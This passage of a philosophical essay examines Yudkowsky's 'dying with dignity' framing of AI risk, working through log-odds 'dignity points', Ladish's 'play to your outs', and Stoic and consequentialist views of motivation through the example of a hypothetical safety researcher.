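Yudkowsky thinks humanity could survive such bad odds, even if nobody bets on a miracle, because his own picture of AI must be wrong somewhere. Most of the mistakes will make things worse, just as an engineer who misunderstands rockets usually gets an earlier explosion. But one of them might make things easier, and then a lot will depend on who is ready to use it. Suppose two rival companies unexpectedly agree to stop training new systems for six months. A team with a working audit and a reputation for telling the truth could use those months well, while a team that had spent its money on a plan requiring some other miracle would have little to offer. So the work that earns points is also the best preparation for good luck. Yudkowsky grants that, in principle, people who collected enough points might not die at all, but he immediately tells his readers not to get their hopes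 up.

### How the points work

Dignity points measure changes in humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the probability of survival, *p*, divided by the probability of extinction, and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. In base 2,

log odds = log₂ (*p* / (1 − *p*)).

At 50% the odds are 1 to 1 and the log odds are 0. At 1% the odds are 1 to 99 and the log odds are about −6.63. Each increase of 1 in the log odds doubles the odds and counts as one bit, or one dignity point.

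If humanity's chance of survival starts at 1%, one more point doubles the odds to 2 to 99, or 1.98%. If it starts at 50%, one more point doubles the odds to 2 to 1, or 66.7%. The probability rises by 0.98 percentage points in the first case and 16.7 in the second, about 17 times as much.

Yudkowsky writes that a project earns one bit by doubling humanity's *chance* of survival. This is nearly right when the chance is small, since going from 1% to 2% earns 1.01 bits. It would be badly wrong at 50%, where doubling the chance would make survival certain and earn infinitely many bits.

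One sensible reason to use this scale at very bad odds is that it shows gains too small to see on a graph of ordinary probabilities, such as a rise from 0.001% to 0.002%. Starting from 0.001%, ten doublings of the odds would bring humanity's chance of survival to about 1%, and seven more would take it past 50%. If all seventeen are needed, the first is as necessary as the last, and whoever achieves it deserves as much credit. This helps the researcher only if she thinks that other people may achieve the rest. If the other sixteen never come, her doubling was worth 0.001 percentage points, which is still 80,000 lives in expectation, but one of the later doublings would have been worth more than a billion. Yudkowsky expected a handful of projects to add a few bits, and then more bad news.

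On this scale, the career that raises humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 1.01% is worth about 0.0145 points to humanity, or 1.45 personal points to her at Yudkowsky's conversion rate. An increase from 50% to 50.01% would be worth only 0.0006 points to humanity, although both increases would save 800,000 lives in expectation.

### When points and probability disagree

Whenever the probability of survival rises, the log odds rise too. So if the researcher knows how each of two projects would change humanity's current chance of survival, dignity points and probability will always rank them the same way. The tedious audit beats the brave protest on either measure. In choices like this, replacing the goal of survival with the goal of dignity would change only her feelings, not which project she chooses.

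The measures lead to different choices when she has to decide how hard to work at different times. If she can get through only one exhausting year in her life, it might earn a tenth of a point whenever she did it. That year would add 1.73 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival if the chance were 50%, but only 0.07, about a twenty-fourth as much, if it were 1%. Someone who cared only about points would have no reason to prefer one year to another. But Yudkowsky says that he fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, and that he borrowed against his future to do it and burned himself out to some degree. By 2022 he was trying a little less hard and being a little kinder to himself. This is also Ruby's policy, and it follows from the slope of the curve, which the points don't reflect.

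Points are also a bad guide to whether she should work on AI at all. She may be unable to say whether humanity's chance of survival is 0.1% or 0.001%, and doubling either figure earns one point. But doubling 0.1% saves 8 million lives in expectation, while doubling 0.001% saves 80,000. If she could save 200,000 people by going into public health instead, she needs to know which figure is closer to the truth.

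The most troublesome disagreement is over projects that may not work. A sixty-second summary of Yudkowsky's post gives three options for someone who has lost heart. She could try to change her psychology, which is hard. She could also change her beliefs and decide that there is hope after all, or change her goal from survival to raising the log odds of survival. The summary warns that changing either beliefs or goals is risky, because the best plan after the change may differ from the best plan before it. Its author thinks Yudkowsky prefers to change the goal because someone who talks herself into believing that a plan will work will draw other false conclusions from that belief.

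That comparison may well be right, but changing the goal can itself do a lot of damage. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is 1% and the researcher can spend the next ten years on one of two projects. She can build a monitoring tool that is certain to raise the chance to 2%, or she can work on a new method of training AI systems that has a 10% chance of succeeding. If the method succeeds, humanity's chance rises to 20%, and if it fails, the chance stays at 1%.

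The tool earns 1.01 points. With the new method, humanity's overall chance of survival is

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%,

and going from 1% to 2.9% earns 1.56 points. So the new method is better, and a consequentialist would agree, since it saves 72 million more lives in expectation than the tool does.

But she could easily do the sum in another way. She might ask how many points she will have if the method works, how many if it doesn't, and what the average is. Going from 1% to 20% earns 4.63 points and staying at 1% earns none, so the average is

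0.1 × 4.63 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.46 points,

less than half of what the tool earns. Now she builds the tool.

Both sums use log odds and the same facts, but they differ because the logarithm shrinks large gains. Going from 1% to 20% adds nineteen times as much probability as going from 1% to 2%, but earns fewer than five times as many points. Averaging points therefore makes her too cautious while humanity's chance is low and too reckless when it is above 50%. If humanity's chance were 90%, averaging would lead her to prefer a 5% chance of raising it to 99.9% over a certain rise to 91%, even though the certain rise would save about twice as many lives in expectation.

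It would also penalize her for finding things out. Once she has committed to the new method, humanity's overall chance of survival is 2.9%. A year later she learns whether the method works, so her estimate will become either 20% or 1%. Her average estimate is still 2.9%, because learning the result doesn't change the chance of survival, but her average log odds fall by 1.1 points. She could keep them higher by not looking at the results, and Yudkowsky regards refusing to look as about the least dignified thing a person can do.

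Yudkowsky almost certainly intended the overall calculation, because he writes of humanity's log odds as a single quantity, and a single probability already takes account of everything she is unsure about. But the averaging mistake is tempting for exactly the people he was writing for, who take up dignity points because they want to be sure of achieving something. She is sure of her point if she builds the tool, but if she works on the new method, she has a nine in ten chance of finishing with nothing to show for ten years. She can protect herself by counting the points when she makes the attempt, as Yudkowsky does for MIRI, so that she keeps her 1.56 whether or not the method works.

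A better argument for the tool is that her 10% is probably too optimistic. The new method beats the tool only if its chance of working is above about 5.3%, and Yudkowsky would expect the true chance to be far below her first guess. If she chooses the tool for that reason, she is still trying to save as many people as she can.

### Whether it amounts to giving up

A LessWrong user called AI_WAIFU objected that, whatever the odds and whatever the best course of action, saying you are trying to help humanity die with dignity is emotionally the same as giving up. AI_WAIFU wrote that they wouldn't fight nearly as hard for dignity as for the future they want, and that if humanity does survive, they don't want to look back and see that they had adopted such a goal. They also predicted that the post would push people into ineffective gloom. They intended to think carefully about their next move,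 come up with a plan and get to work.

Bensinger seems right to read this as a claim about psychology, not about the odds, and Yudkowsky has no good reason to reject the claim. If AI_WAIFU works harder with survival in mind, then AI_WAIFU should forget about dignity, because the harder work raises the odds more and so earns more dignity.

Another reader defended the post with a story about a man who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. As the evidence against time travel mounts, he refuses to consider giving up because the stakes are too high. If he had accepted the evidence, he might have invented a flying car. On this reading, Yudkowsky was telling people where they could still accomplish something. The story is a good answer to anyone who stays cheerful by ignoring the evidence, but AI_WAIFU hadn't proposed to do that.

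Readers reacted to the post in very different ways. One concluded that the experts had no plan and resolved to work on alignment. Another said it had brought them to tears. Someone suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, thinking it would be more motivating and no less accurate.

### Playing to one's outs

Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts Yudkowsky's strategy but not the phrase "dying with dignity". He is willing to assume that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximize its log odds of survival. But he finds the phrase depressing, because it usually describes terminally ill people who accept death and stop fighting it. His alternative comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. If a player is far enough behind, limiting the damage only makes her lose more slowly. She should instead work out which cards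 could still win her the game, which players call her outs, and play so that she wins if one of them turns up.

Suppose she has forty cards left in her deck and two of them would win. She has a 5% chance of drawing one next turn. If she can hold on for an extra turn and draw twice, her chance rises to 9.9%. She knows she will probably lose, but she still plays carefully. Ladish wants to approach AI the same way. He enjoys thinking about how good the future could be, and says this hope gets him up in the morning without changing his estimate of the odds.

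Several people pointed out that the comparison fails in an important way, because a *Magic* player knows what is in her deck but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive. One of them recommended imagining somebody screaming "you do not know all your outs" until it sinks in. People who forget this will play to the outs they have thought of and may ruin other outs without noticing.

This could happen to the researcher. Suppose that 0.2 percentage points of humanity's 1% chance of survival come from an out she knows about, a new law, and the other 0.8 come from possibilities nobody has identified yet. She runs a ruthless campaign for the law and doubles its share to 0.4. But the campaign makes the AI companies distrust everyone who works on safety, which halves the rest, also to 0.4. Humanity's chance is now 0.8%, so she has lost about a third of a dignity point by playing hard to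 her out. Another critic made the related point that if a game player's best hope is that the next few turns will go less badly than she fears, she should make good moves and not stake everything on one card.

Ladish had anticipated part of this. He tells people not to bet on a particular clever scheme, and says that anyone without a real out should look for one, perhaps by searching for new approaches to alignment or for talented people. But he thinks it is legitimate to work on something that has to go right in any successful plan, even if the rest of the plan will probably fail. For example, if every way of surviving that the researcher can imagine requires people to notice when an AI system is deceiving them, she can work on detecting deception without guessing which of those ways will come about. In reply to his critics, Ladish admitted that he didn't currently know of any outs and was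 working on things he thought an out might require.

After that admission, Ladish's advice is hard to tell apart from Yudkowsky's, as Ladish himself says. Both want people to build skills and resources for a chance that nobody can yet describe. Ladish fears that Yudkowsky's language discourages people from looking for plans. A word like "outs" probably encourages them to look, but it may also encourage them to think they have found one.

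### Points as a motive

Nine days after Yudkowsky's post, the alignment researcher Alex Turner published an essay called "Emotionally Confronting a Probably-Doomed World: Against Motivation Via Dignity Points". A person can reject dignity points without wanting reassurance. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader said that no longer having to believe in success felt like having the ground under her feet, and that the ground was a more joyful place to live. Turner replied that this seemed true to him, though it had been false in some periods of his life.

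Points are a strange thing to want, which is one reason to be wary of working for them. The researcher began because she didn't want eight billion people to die. A point is a rough measure of how much she has helped them, and it has no value apart from that. A man who gave money away to raise his generosity score would be self-indulgent in Williams's sense. Counting a hundred personal points for every one of humanity's, as Yudkowsky does, makes this worse because it draws her attention to her own total.

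Still, people often use scores without forgetting what they're for. Parishioners raising money for a church roof may track donations on a painted thermometer and get excited as it fills, but hardly any of them come to care more about the thermometer than about the roof. If somebody colors in too much of it, though, the treasurer will notice when the roofer's bill arrives, whereas nothing will ever show the researcher that she overestimated her effect on the odds. If she uses points at all, she should probably use them to compare projects before she starts, and get her encouragement from nearer goals, such as finding the planted flaws.

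A commenter defending desperate measures made a more sweeping objection. He wrote that dignity exists only in human minds, so it won't matter once there are none, and that what counts is what happens, not how hard we try. Someone replied that Yudkowsky equates dignity with reducing the risk, which is worth doing whether or not anybody is left to remember it. The objection does count against Yudkowsky's remarks about how humanity will look on its tombstone, since nobody will be there to read it.

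If everyone dies, judging people by the outcome gives the same grade to someone who doubled the odds of survival and someone who halved them, so a researcher can't use that standard to decide what to do next.

Bensinger liked both Yudkowsky's post and AI_WAIFU's reply. He thought Yudkowsky was guarding against losing sight of reality and AI_WAIFU against losing motivation, and that people differ in which they are more likely to lose. He wouldn't recommend the dignity frame to everyone, and suggested trying several and keeping whichever works, since each person knows herself best. This is sensible advice about mood, because the researcher could spend a month thinking about dignity and a month thinking about outs, and would soon notice which made her more motivated to work. She would find it much harder to notice that one of them had led her to build the monitoring tool when the new method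 was worth 72 million more lives. To catch that mistake, she would do better to show her figures to a colleague who doesn't care how many points she gets.

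## Whether a consequentialist can use these attitudes

The colleague who checks the researcher's figures may be a consequentialist, and he may wonder why she appeals to dignity, the Stoic archer or duty. She thinks her career will save 800,000 lives in expectation, and in his view that is reason enough to pursue it.

### What the expected value settles

*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World*, a short post about expected utility (EU), takes the colleague's side. It argues that even if humanity is probably doomed, the expected value of trying hard is about as great as that of saving a planetary civilization, an idea it credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. This depends on how big the future could be. If the researcher raises the chance of survival by one in ten thousand, survival would have to mean at least 80 trillion lives for her work to be worth as much as saving the 8 billion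 people now alive (0.0001 × 80 trillion = 8 billion). People who expect humanity to spread through space think the number could be far larger.

The author also argues that gloomy emotions can be useful when they are about something a person can affect. When they are about something she can't affect, feeling bad helps nobody, so she should feel the blow and then go on maximizing expected value. The author compares worrying about a fixed amount of doom to worrying about sunk costs, which are money already spent that can't be recovered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces consequentialism with a similar thought, that worrying about the past is no more useful than crying over spilled milk.

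The comparison works well for choosing between projects. Humanity's existing 1% chance is the same whether the researcher picks the tedious audit or the brave protest, so she can leave it out.

It works less well for grief. Someone who sits through a terrible film because the ticket was expensive is reasoning badly, and she may leave if a friend points this out. A grieving widower isn't reasoning badly, and nobody expects him to cheer up when told that his sadness won't bring his wife back.

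Epictetus gives nearly the same instruction for a different reason. He thinks extinction wouldn't be bad for the researcher herself, so she has nothing to be distressed about. The post's author can agree that extinction would be as bad as she fears, and adds only that her distress won't prevent it. This is much easier to believe, but it helps her less when she is distressed, because people can keep worrying even when they know it does no good, as insomniacs do when they worry about not sleeping.

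So the expected-value argument can justify the researcher's work without motivating her to do it. A reader of the post cites Karl Popper's saying that optimism is a duty, because people who think effort is hopeless don't try. That is probably true of many people, though not everyone, since the author seems to be a pessimist who does try. If it is true of the researcher, more calculation won't get her back to work, and her colleague might reasonably suggest the Stoics after all.

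### What makes an act right and how to choose one

A consequentialist who suggests these attitudes would be inconsistent if consequentialists had to weigh up outcomes every time they acted, but most consequentialists think they don't. In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) separated an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for deciding what to do, though people often expect an ethical theory to provide both. Similarly, the healthiest diet for a person is whichever one will keep her healthiest, but she would be foolish to choose her lunch by trying to predict her blood pressure decades from now.

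Bales was answering critics who said nobody could apply act utilitarianism, which counts an act as right if no alternative would produce more good. The Polish version of the paper, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), goes through their examples. The critics argued that someone who stops to compare the benefits of rescuing a drowning man and leaving him has in effect already decided to leave him. They also argued that calculating is itself an act, so a strict calculator would have to calculate whether to calculate, and so on without end. Bales allows that these may be good objections to one way of making decisions, but thinks they don't bear on whether act utilitarianism's account of rightness is true.

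Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, describes how a person might keep a goal while focusing on something else. A very competitive tennis player learns that his obsession with winning is making him play badly. His coach tells him to devote himself to the game and think less about his performance. He does, comes to enjoy tennis more for its own sake, and plays better. He hasn't deceived himself, because he still knows he wants to win, and he would have given up the new approach if his game hadn't improved. Irvine's player, by contrast, adopts playing well as a goal, which she can reach even if she loses.

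Railton's sophisticated consequentialist treats doing good as this player treats winning. She is committed to living the life that does the most good, but not to thinking about the good at every step, and most of the time she may act out of friendship, curiosity or habit. But she must be someone who would try to change her way of living if she found that it did less good than another life open to her. *Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston, 2014) classes views like Railton's as indirect utilitarianism.

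Derek Parfit makes a similar point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) about a writer called Kate, who cares more about her books than about her own happiness. She works until she collapses, and is sometimes very depressed. But if she cared less about the books, she would find the work boring and be even less happy. So someone who wanted Kate to be as happy as possible would have to advise her not to make happiness her main concern. Parfit thinks consequentialists may similarly have to advise people against always trying to do the most good. He doesn't consider this an objection to consequentialism, since people who follow the advice bring about better results.

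Consequentialists could have reason to adopt another ethical theory altogether. Railton imagines a demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people don't follow Kant's ethics. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. By the same reasoning, they would have to become Stoics if only Stoics could prevent extinction.

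Both philosophers define the right act as the one that would *actually* have the best results, though Railton says he could have made virtually the same argument with expected value. The choice of definition matters for a cause that will probably fail. By the researcher's figures, her career has a one in ten thousand chance of making the difference between survival and extinction. If her audits do no other good and rightness depends on actual results, she can be 99.99% sure that the right choice was some other career in which she would have helped a few people. Similarly, insurance on a house that never burns down is a waste of money judged by what happened, but buying it was still sensible. A consequentialist who works on a cause like hers should therefore either define rightness by expected value or accept that she is almost certainly acting wrongly.

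### When conduct shouldn't depend on other people

Bales discusses an objection from the philosopher Richard Brandt about a war that may be lost. A Frenchman is living in England, where the government has asked people to save fuel by heating their rooms to no more than 50°F, but he would like 70°F. He reasons that if most people obey, a little extra gas won't affect the war, and if most people disobey, the war is lost anyway and he may as well be warm. So he turns up the heating in either case, and if everyone thinks like him, they will lose the war. Bales grants that the Frenchman escapes a sacrifice he ought to share, but blames his method of deciding.

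The researcher could talk herself out of work in the same way. She could reason that if enough people are working on AI safety, they don't need her, and if too few are, everyone will die whatever she does. This leaves out the case where the result is close enough for one person to change it. That case is very unlikely, but it accounts for all of the 800,000 lives she saves in expectation.

In *When Utilitarians Should Be Virtue Theorists*, Jamieson (2007) discusses global environmental change, a real problem with this structure. He argues that utilitarians should "lie, cheat, steal, even appropriate Aristotle" when that brings about the best outcomes, and that appropriating Aristotle does so here. He thinks people will get the best results if they generally don't let their own behaviour depend on what everyone else does. Someone who will cut her emissions only if her neighbours cut theirs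 has a reason to wait for them, and they have the same reason to wait for her. She will do better if she becomes someone who lives modestly whatever her neighbours do. Jamieson thinks of virtues as sources of behaviour that don't depend on calculation, although a virtuous person can still deliberate.

Something similar could happen in a small research field. Suppose a hundred people work on a problem, and each will continue only if at least ninety others do. If ten leave to have children or to earn more money, each of the remaining ninety has only 89 colleagues, so they all leave too. If those ninety had been the kind of people who carry on regardless, the field would have lost only ten people. Pessimism probably spreads like this to some extent, because people judge whether a cause is hopeless partly by who has given up on it.

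But her field differs from the climate in that the value of research depends heavily on what other people have already done. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, so a person can see that she should emit less without knowing what her neighbours are doing. Suppose the researcher's tool for detecting tampered logs would raise humanity's chance of survival by 0.008 percentage points if nobody else built one. If a team in another city is about to finish the same tool, hers might add only 0.001 points, and she should work on something else. A researcher who took pride in ignoring what others do would waste a lot of time.

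Conditional behaviour is also more useful among a few companies than among billions of consumers. A driver can't offer to sell her car on the condition that everyone else sells theirs, because nobody could collect or check the promises. Five AI companies could agree that each will pause if the other four do, and could hire inspectors. A company that paused unconditionally might set an example, or it might lose its influence over the rest. Railton expects consequentialists to recommend improving such arrangements rather than setting out individually to save the world. He points out that where a public disaster service exists, untrained volunteers who rush to help may get in its way.

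So Jamieson's argument applies to whether she keeps working and whether she reports results honestly, neither of which should depend on what her colleagues are doing. It doesn't apply to what she works on or what her company should offer its competitors.

Jamieson also mentions that a choice may have value for what it expresses as well as for its outcome. He calls Hill's essay on symbolic protest the deepest general discussion of these issues he knows. Accepting expressive value is a larger step for a utilitarian than accepting the rest of the argument, because she must either explain what good the expression does or admit that she is now counting something besides welfare.

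### Traits worth acquiring

A consequentialist who decides to cultivate virtues still has to decide which ones. Jamieson acknowledges in a note, following the philosopher James Griffin, that this seems to require working out exactly which traits produce the most good, the kind of calculation the consequentialist hoped to avoid. But she has to do it only occasionally, and a rough answer may be enough.

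Stefan Schubert and Lucius Caviola give a rough answer in "Virtues for Real-World Utilitarians" (2021). They look for traits that a person could realistically acquire and that would greatly increase the good she does. They list moderate altruism, moral expansiveness (concern for distant people and other beings), a focus on effectiveness, truth-seeking, collaborativeness and determination. Jamieson had suggested adding cooperativeness to the traditional virtues, and was surprised that ancient and modern writers had neglected it.

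Their second requirement rules out a lot of heroic advice. Suppose that the researcher would get 50% more done if she never felt afraid, but has only a 2% chance of becoming fearless. She would get 10% more done if she slept properly, and has an 80% chance of learning to do that. Trying to become fearless would raise her expected output by 0.02 × 50% = 1%, or 8,000 lives, while trying to sleep better would raise it by 0.8 × 10% = 8%, or 64,000 lives. If she has time for only one, she should work on her sleep.

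Railton uses a character called Juan to explain why utilitarians recommend only moderate altruism. Asked how he can devote so much attention to his wife when other people need help more, Juan replies that he doesn't trust people who think they are saints, and that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out or lose touch. In his experience, those who keep going usually manage to fit their good works into a life that doesn't make them miserable.

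Neither courage nor calm is on Schubert and Caviola's list, but determination overlaps with them somewhat, and either trait could belong on the list for a particular person. The researcher would have to ask whether it would help her in particular. A calm person who already does careful work might gain more from learning to disagree with her boss.

### Staying calm while aiming at the outcome

Staying steady is the easiest of the three uses of Stoic ideas for a consequentialist to accept, because the researcher is only asking whether calm makes her more useful. One meditator who expects catastrophe says he can be at peace while working hard against it, even while believing that nothing he does will make a difference. He stops wanting the thought of catastrophe to go away and stops grasping for hope, but he doesn't redefine success. His deliberate reasoning still aims at making the biggest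 contribution he can, since he thinks it is separate from the processes that produce his feelings.

He compares this to playing video games in which enemies keep coming until the player dies. Nobody can win such a game, but plenty of people play as hard as they can and enjoy it. He recognizes the main difference, which is that a player can watch her progress and try to last longer than she did the day before, while the researcher has no progress to watch. He also admits that his calm may be a fluke, since he noticed it only that day, and that he hasn't managed to explain how he achieved it.

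One of his readers objected that people with no chance of helping should look for work with better odds. The calm man agreed that people should do whatever is most likely to help. He had chosen a hopeless case as an extreme example because someone who can be at peace in that situation can be at peace in any other.

The reader is right about what to do, and for a cause with a 1% chance the two of them would give the same advice. But practising hopelessness is risky. If the researcher trains herself to believe that nothing she does matters, she will see the audit and the protest as each worth zero lives and have no reason to prefer the audit. To use the technique safely, she has to remember the 800,000 lives even while she is calm.

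She may also lose something useful along with the distress. Suppose she loses five hours of work a week to worry, or 250 hours in a fifty-week year. At ten lives an hour, as calculated earlier, that is 2,500 lives a year in expectation. If the same worry makes her recheck her tests, and once a year she catches a flaw whose correction saves more lives than that in expectation, she should keep worrying. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* implies that she should worry about the tests and be calm about the rest of the world, but few people can control their anxiety so precisely.

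Calm also affects other people. Another reader of the meditator's account, a father, said that his fury at those who endanger his children motivates him more than resignation would. He thinks ordinary listeners who hear a terrible danger described without anger conclude that the speaker doesn't believe in it. The meditator answered that he is less inclined to believe angry speakers. Both reactions are common, so the researcher might do well to stay calm while working on her data and let some of her alarm show when a legislator asks what she thinks.

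### Judging herself by her effort

A consequentialist can also let the researcher judge herself by her effort, even though he judges her acts by their results. Railton separates the question of whether someone acted wrongly from the question of whether anyone should blame her, and blaming is an act with its own consequences. In Parfit's example, Clare gives her own child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. On the consequentialist view she acts wrongly, but she does so out of a love for her child that it would be wrong for her to lose, so Parfit calls it blameless wrongdoing. Similarly, if the researcher's self-reproach would only make her work worse, a consequentialist has no reason to want her to feel it.

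The consequentialist does have to count choosing a project as part of her effort. Someone who works as hard as she can for five years on a project she chose in an afternoon hasn't done her best. In an earlier example, the researcher had to choose between two five-year projects that differed by 480,000 lives. If a week spent comparing them gives her even a 10% chance of switching from the worse one to the better one, that week is worth 48,000 lives in expectation, compared with 400 for an ordinary forty-hour week. Yet she will probably feel that she worked harder in the ordinary week.

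She must also judge herself separately from the project. If her monitoring tool doesn't work, she can honestly say that she did well, but she has to tell her funder that the tool doesn't work and stop building it. This separation may be the main practical attraction of judging by effort, because people who think a failed project makes them a failure have a strong motive to keep insisting that it succeeded.

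Finally, she has to be willing to drop the standard if it makes her less useful, just as Railton's tennis player would drop his new approach if he played worse. Someone like AI_WAIFU, who expected to fight harder for survival than for dignity, should probably count results instead.

### Whether outcomes are indifferent

The Stoic claim that only virtue is good, however, contradicts any ordinary form of consequentialism. If the survival of eight billion people isn't good, then saving 800,000 in expectation isn't good either, and the researcher's colleague loses his only reason for wanting her to do the audit.

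The Stoics couldn't accept a form of consequentialism in which virtue is the only good and people should produce as much of it as possible. Cato denied that a happy life becomes more desirable by lasting longer, so on his view there would be nothing to add up. This form of consequentialism would make extinction terrible, because extinction would put an end to virtue, but it would also have strange implications. If hardship makes people brave and generous, a consequentialist might have to leave them in danger for the sake of their characters.

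Thomas Hurka has a better proposal in *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001). He argues that loving a good thing for its own sake is also good, as is hating an evil one, and that virtue consists in attitudes like these. He adds that an attitude's value is always smaller than the good or evil of its object. Otherwise it might be worth letting a man break his leg so that his friends could feel sorry for him. A consequentialist can accept all of this by counting virtue among the good things that acts bring about.

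On Hurka's view, even if the researcher fails and everyone dies, her concern for the people she tried to save will still have been a good thing, though not nearly good enough to make up for their deaths.

It also won't change which project she should choose. Suppose Hurka's limit applies to lives in expectation. The protest would save 80,000, so the concern she shows in it is worth less than another 80,000, and the total is below 160,000. The audit would save 800,000 even if she did it with no good feeling. If she cares about the survival of everyone, not just the part of it that her project adds, then her concern is the same whichever project she picks, and it cancels out. Hurka also thinks a virtuous person cares about things in proportion to how good they are, which is another reason for her to choose the audit.

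Consequentialists disagree about whether virtue has value beyond its results. In *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), Julia Driver counts a trait as a virtue only if it tends to produce good results. *What Even Consequentialists Should Say About the Virtues* (2007) argues that a trait can also qualify by being good in itself. On either view, the researcher's honesty would still be a virtue if humanity died out, since Driver judges traits by their general effects, not by one disaster. But only the second view allows that honesty to have value when it benefits no one.

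Railton's demon example shows that consequentialism might permit someone to persuade herself that outcomes are indifferent because the belief would help her to work. But few people can believe something just because it would be useful, and this belief would also remove her reason for checking whether the work was doing any good. She would do better to believe that the outcome matters enormously but that she needn't think about it all the time.

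### Divided motives

Someone who follows all this advice will have one reason for her work and another motive for doing it. She audits systems because it saves lives in expectation, but her daily motivation may be pride in her craft or a sentence from Epictetus. In "The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories" (1976), Michael Stocker argued that people should be moved by what they value, and that modern theories make this very difficult. In his best-known example, a man called Smith visits you when you are bored in hospital. You are delighted until you realise that he means it when he says he came only because he thought it was his duty. You would be just as disappointed if he had come only because his visit would do the most good.

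This objection is powerful for friendship, because part of what a patient wants from a visitor is to be liked. It is much weaker against an audit. The eight billion people whose lives may depend on the audit want the flaw found, and most of them wouldn't mind if the auditor had been thinking about how much she enjoys puzzles, just as patients mostly don't mind what motivates their surgeon.

*The Alienation Objection* describes another possible reply, that a utilitarian's motives can include direct concern for particular people. On this view, caring about humanity largely means caring about its members individually. The researcher might keep a photograph of her niece on her desk. She would then be motivated by something she really values, although her niece is only one of the people she is working for.

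Stocker's worry also applies, in a subtler form, to the researcher's calm. In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that Railton doesn't solve the problem by keeping consequentialist thoughts out of a friend's motives. Whether a relationship is a friendship depends partly on the conditions that govern it, such as when a person would end it. Someone who would leave you as soon as he could do more good elsewhere may not be your friend, however fond of you he is now. Calm may be similar. If the researcher lets herself be calm only as long as it makes her productive, she has to keep checking her productivity, which makes it harder to be calm.

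Railton could reply that Juan's willingness to question his marriage doesn't destroy it. Juan would want a different life if he thought his own was morally indefensible, but he doesn't routinely wonder whether it is. Sneddon (2009), in *Feeling Utilitarian*, finds this kind of answer incomplete because Railton says too little about moral psychology. It isn't enough to say that a consequentialist may have whatever motives work best if nobody knows which combinations of motives a person can sustain for decades.

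### Habits that sometimes give the wrong answer

The arrangement may also be unstable. Railton admits that a good character will sometimes lead a consequentialist to do what she knows isn't best. In his example, Juan and his wife Linda live in different cities. One week she sounds low, so he buys an extra ticket to visit her, although he knows the money would do more good if he gave it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton concludes that Juan acts wrongly, but that he should remain the sort of man who would go. If he were less devoted to Linda, he might become more cynical and self-centred, and do less good over his life.

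Robert Adams had come close to this in *Motive Utilitarianism* (1976), where he considers applying the test of utility to motives as well as acts. As Railton reports, Adams also discusses a view on which an act is a duty if the most useful kind of conscience would demand it. On that view, Juan might have done what he should. Railton resists this because he thinks even the most useful conscience can demand an act that doesn't have the best results.

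The researcher has a habit like Juan's. She goes home at six to eat with her daughter. Suppose this keeps her from burning out and leaving the field ten years early, which would cut her career by a quarter and mean 200,000 fewer lives saved in expectation. But about once a month, staying late would save fifty more lives than going home. Over forty years, that is 480 evenings and 24,000 lives. If she can't keep the habit and also make exceptions, keeping it saves far more lives than it loses, even though it leads her to do the wrong thing on those 480 evenings.

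She would do even better by staying late on those evenings. Now that she has done the calculation, she can ask every day at half past five whether this is one of them. Someone who thinks that lives are at stake will usually decide that it is, so she may lose the habit within a year. Jamieson criticizes people who are content with rules of thumb while believing that morality requires them to do what is best. He also cites Williams's objection to R. M. Hare's theory that people should live mostly by intuition and sometimes by critical thinking. Williams didn't think anyone could live at both levels at once.

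Railton thinks people already move back and forth between personal and less personal points of view, and that both help give their lives meaning. He is probably right that most people can do this with their families. This is probably harder for someone who believes that an hour of her time is worth ten lives, because from the less personal point of view, so many lives always depend on how she spends it.

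She can decide in advance when to think about the number. She could review the habit with her husband every January, when no deadline is pressing, and change it if it no longer does any good. For the rest of the year, she could promise her six-year-old daughter that she will be home for dinner, so that she has to explain any exception to her daughter before making it.

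## How the original aim gets replaced, and how to tell

In her January review, the researcher can notice a habit that has stopped doing any good, but only if she still wants the good it was meant to do. She took up Stoic ideas to stay steady while she tried to save people. If ten years later she chooses her work by how brave and honest it lets her feel, her habits could pass every review, because she would be checking them against the wrong aim. This is goal replacement, in which a means of staying motivated becomes the aim that guides a person's choices.

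### From a way to stay calm to a new aim

In her first year in the field she sleeps badly, and a friend tells her about the Stoic archer. Every evening she asks herself whether she aimed well that day, and the question takes her mind off the eight billion people who may die. She still chooses projects by how much they would raise humanity's chance of survival.

By her third year she is also judging herself by the question she used to calm herself. She will never learn whether her work made the difference, but she can grade her own conduct every evening, and she usually grades it kindly. A consequentialist needn't object yet, because judging herself by her effort may help her to work. But she could have avoided the risk of replacing her original aim by calming herself with something that gave her no standard to judge herself by, such as a run before bed.

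Soares advises people to stop grading their own effort and character. He writes that we will be measured only by what actually happens, and that nobody will count the moments in which you worked as hard as you could, or search your mind to find out whether you were good. He thinks it makes no sense to ask whether a person is fundamentally good or bad. This advice would help a person keep her original aim, since she can't start working for a good grade if she never grades herself. But most people can't stop just because someone tells them to, so his remark is more useful as a reminder of what the work is for.

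In her fifth year she has to choose between the tedious audit and a campaign of public testimony, which would raise the chance of survival only a tenth as much. She has been judging herself by her courage, and testifying before a hostile committee lets her show far more of it than working on a spreadsheet does. She tells herself, correctly, that testimony is important, but she never compares its effect with the audit's. To prevent this, she could write down how much each project would raise the chance of survival before she thinks about which would make her prouder.

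After ten years, a campaigner may be good at testifying to a committee, have mostly other campaigners as friends, and be paid by her funder to testify. If someone then shows her that the committee ignores its witnesses, she may answer that somebody has to speak up. That can be a good reason to testify, but it isn't the reason she started with, and no evidence about the committee could change her mind. She might notice the change sooner if she had written down in her first year what her work was meant to achieve and what would make her give it up.

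She never decides during these ten years to care less about the eight billion people. If anyone asks, she says sincerely that she is trying to save them.

### Whether people lose track of their own plans

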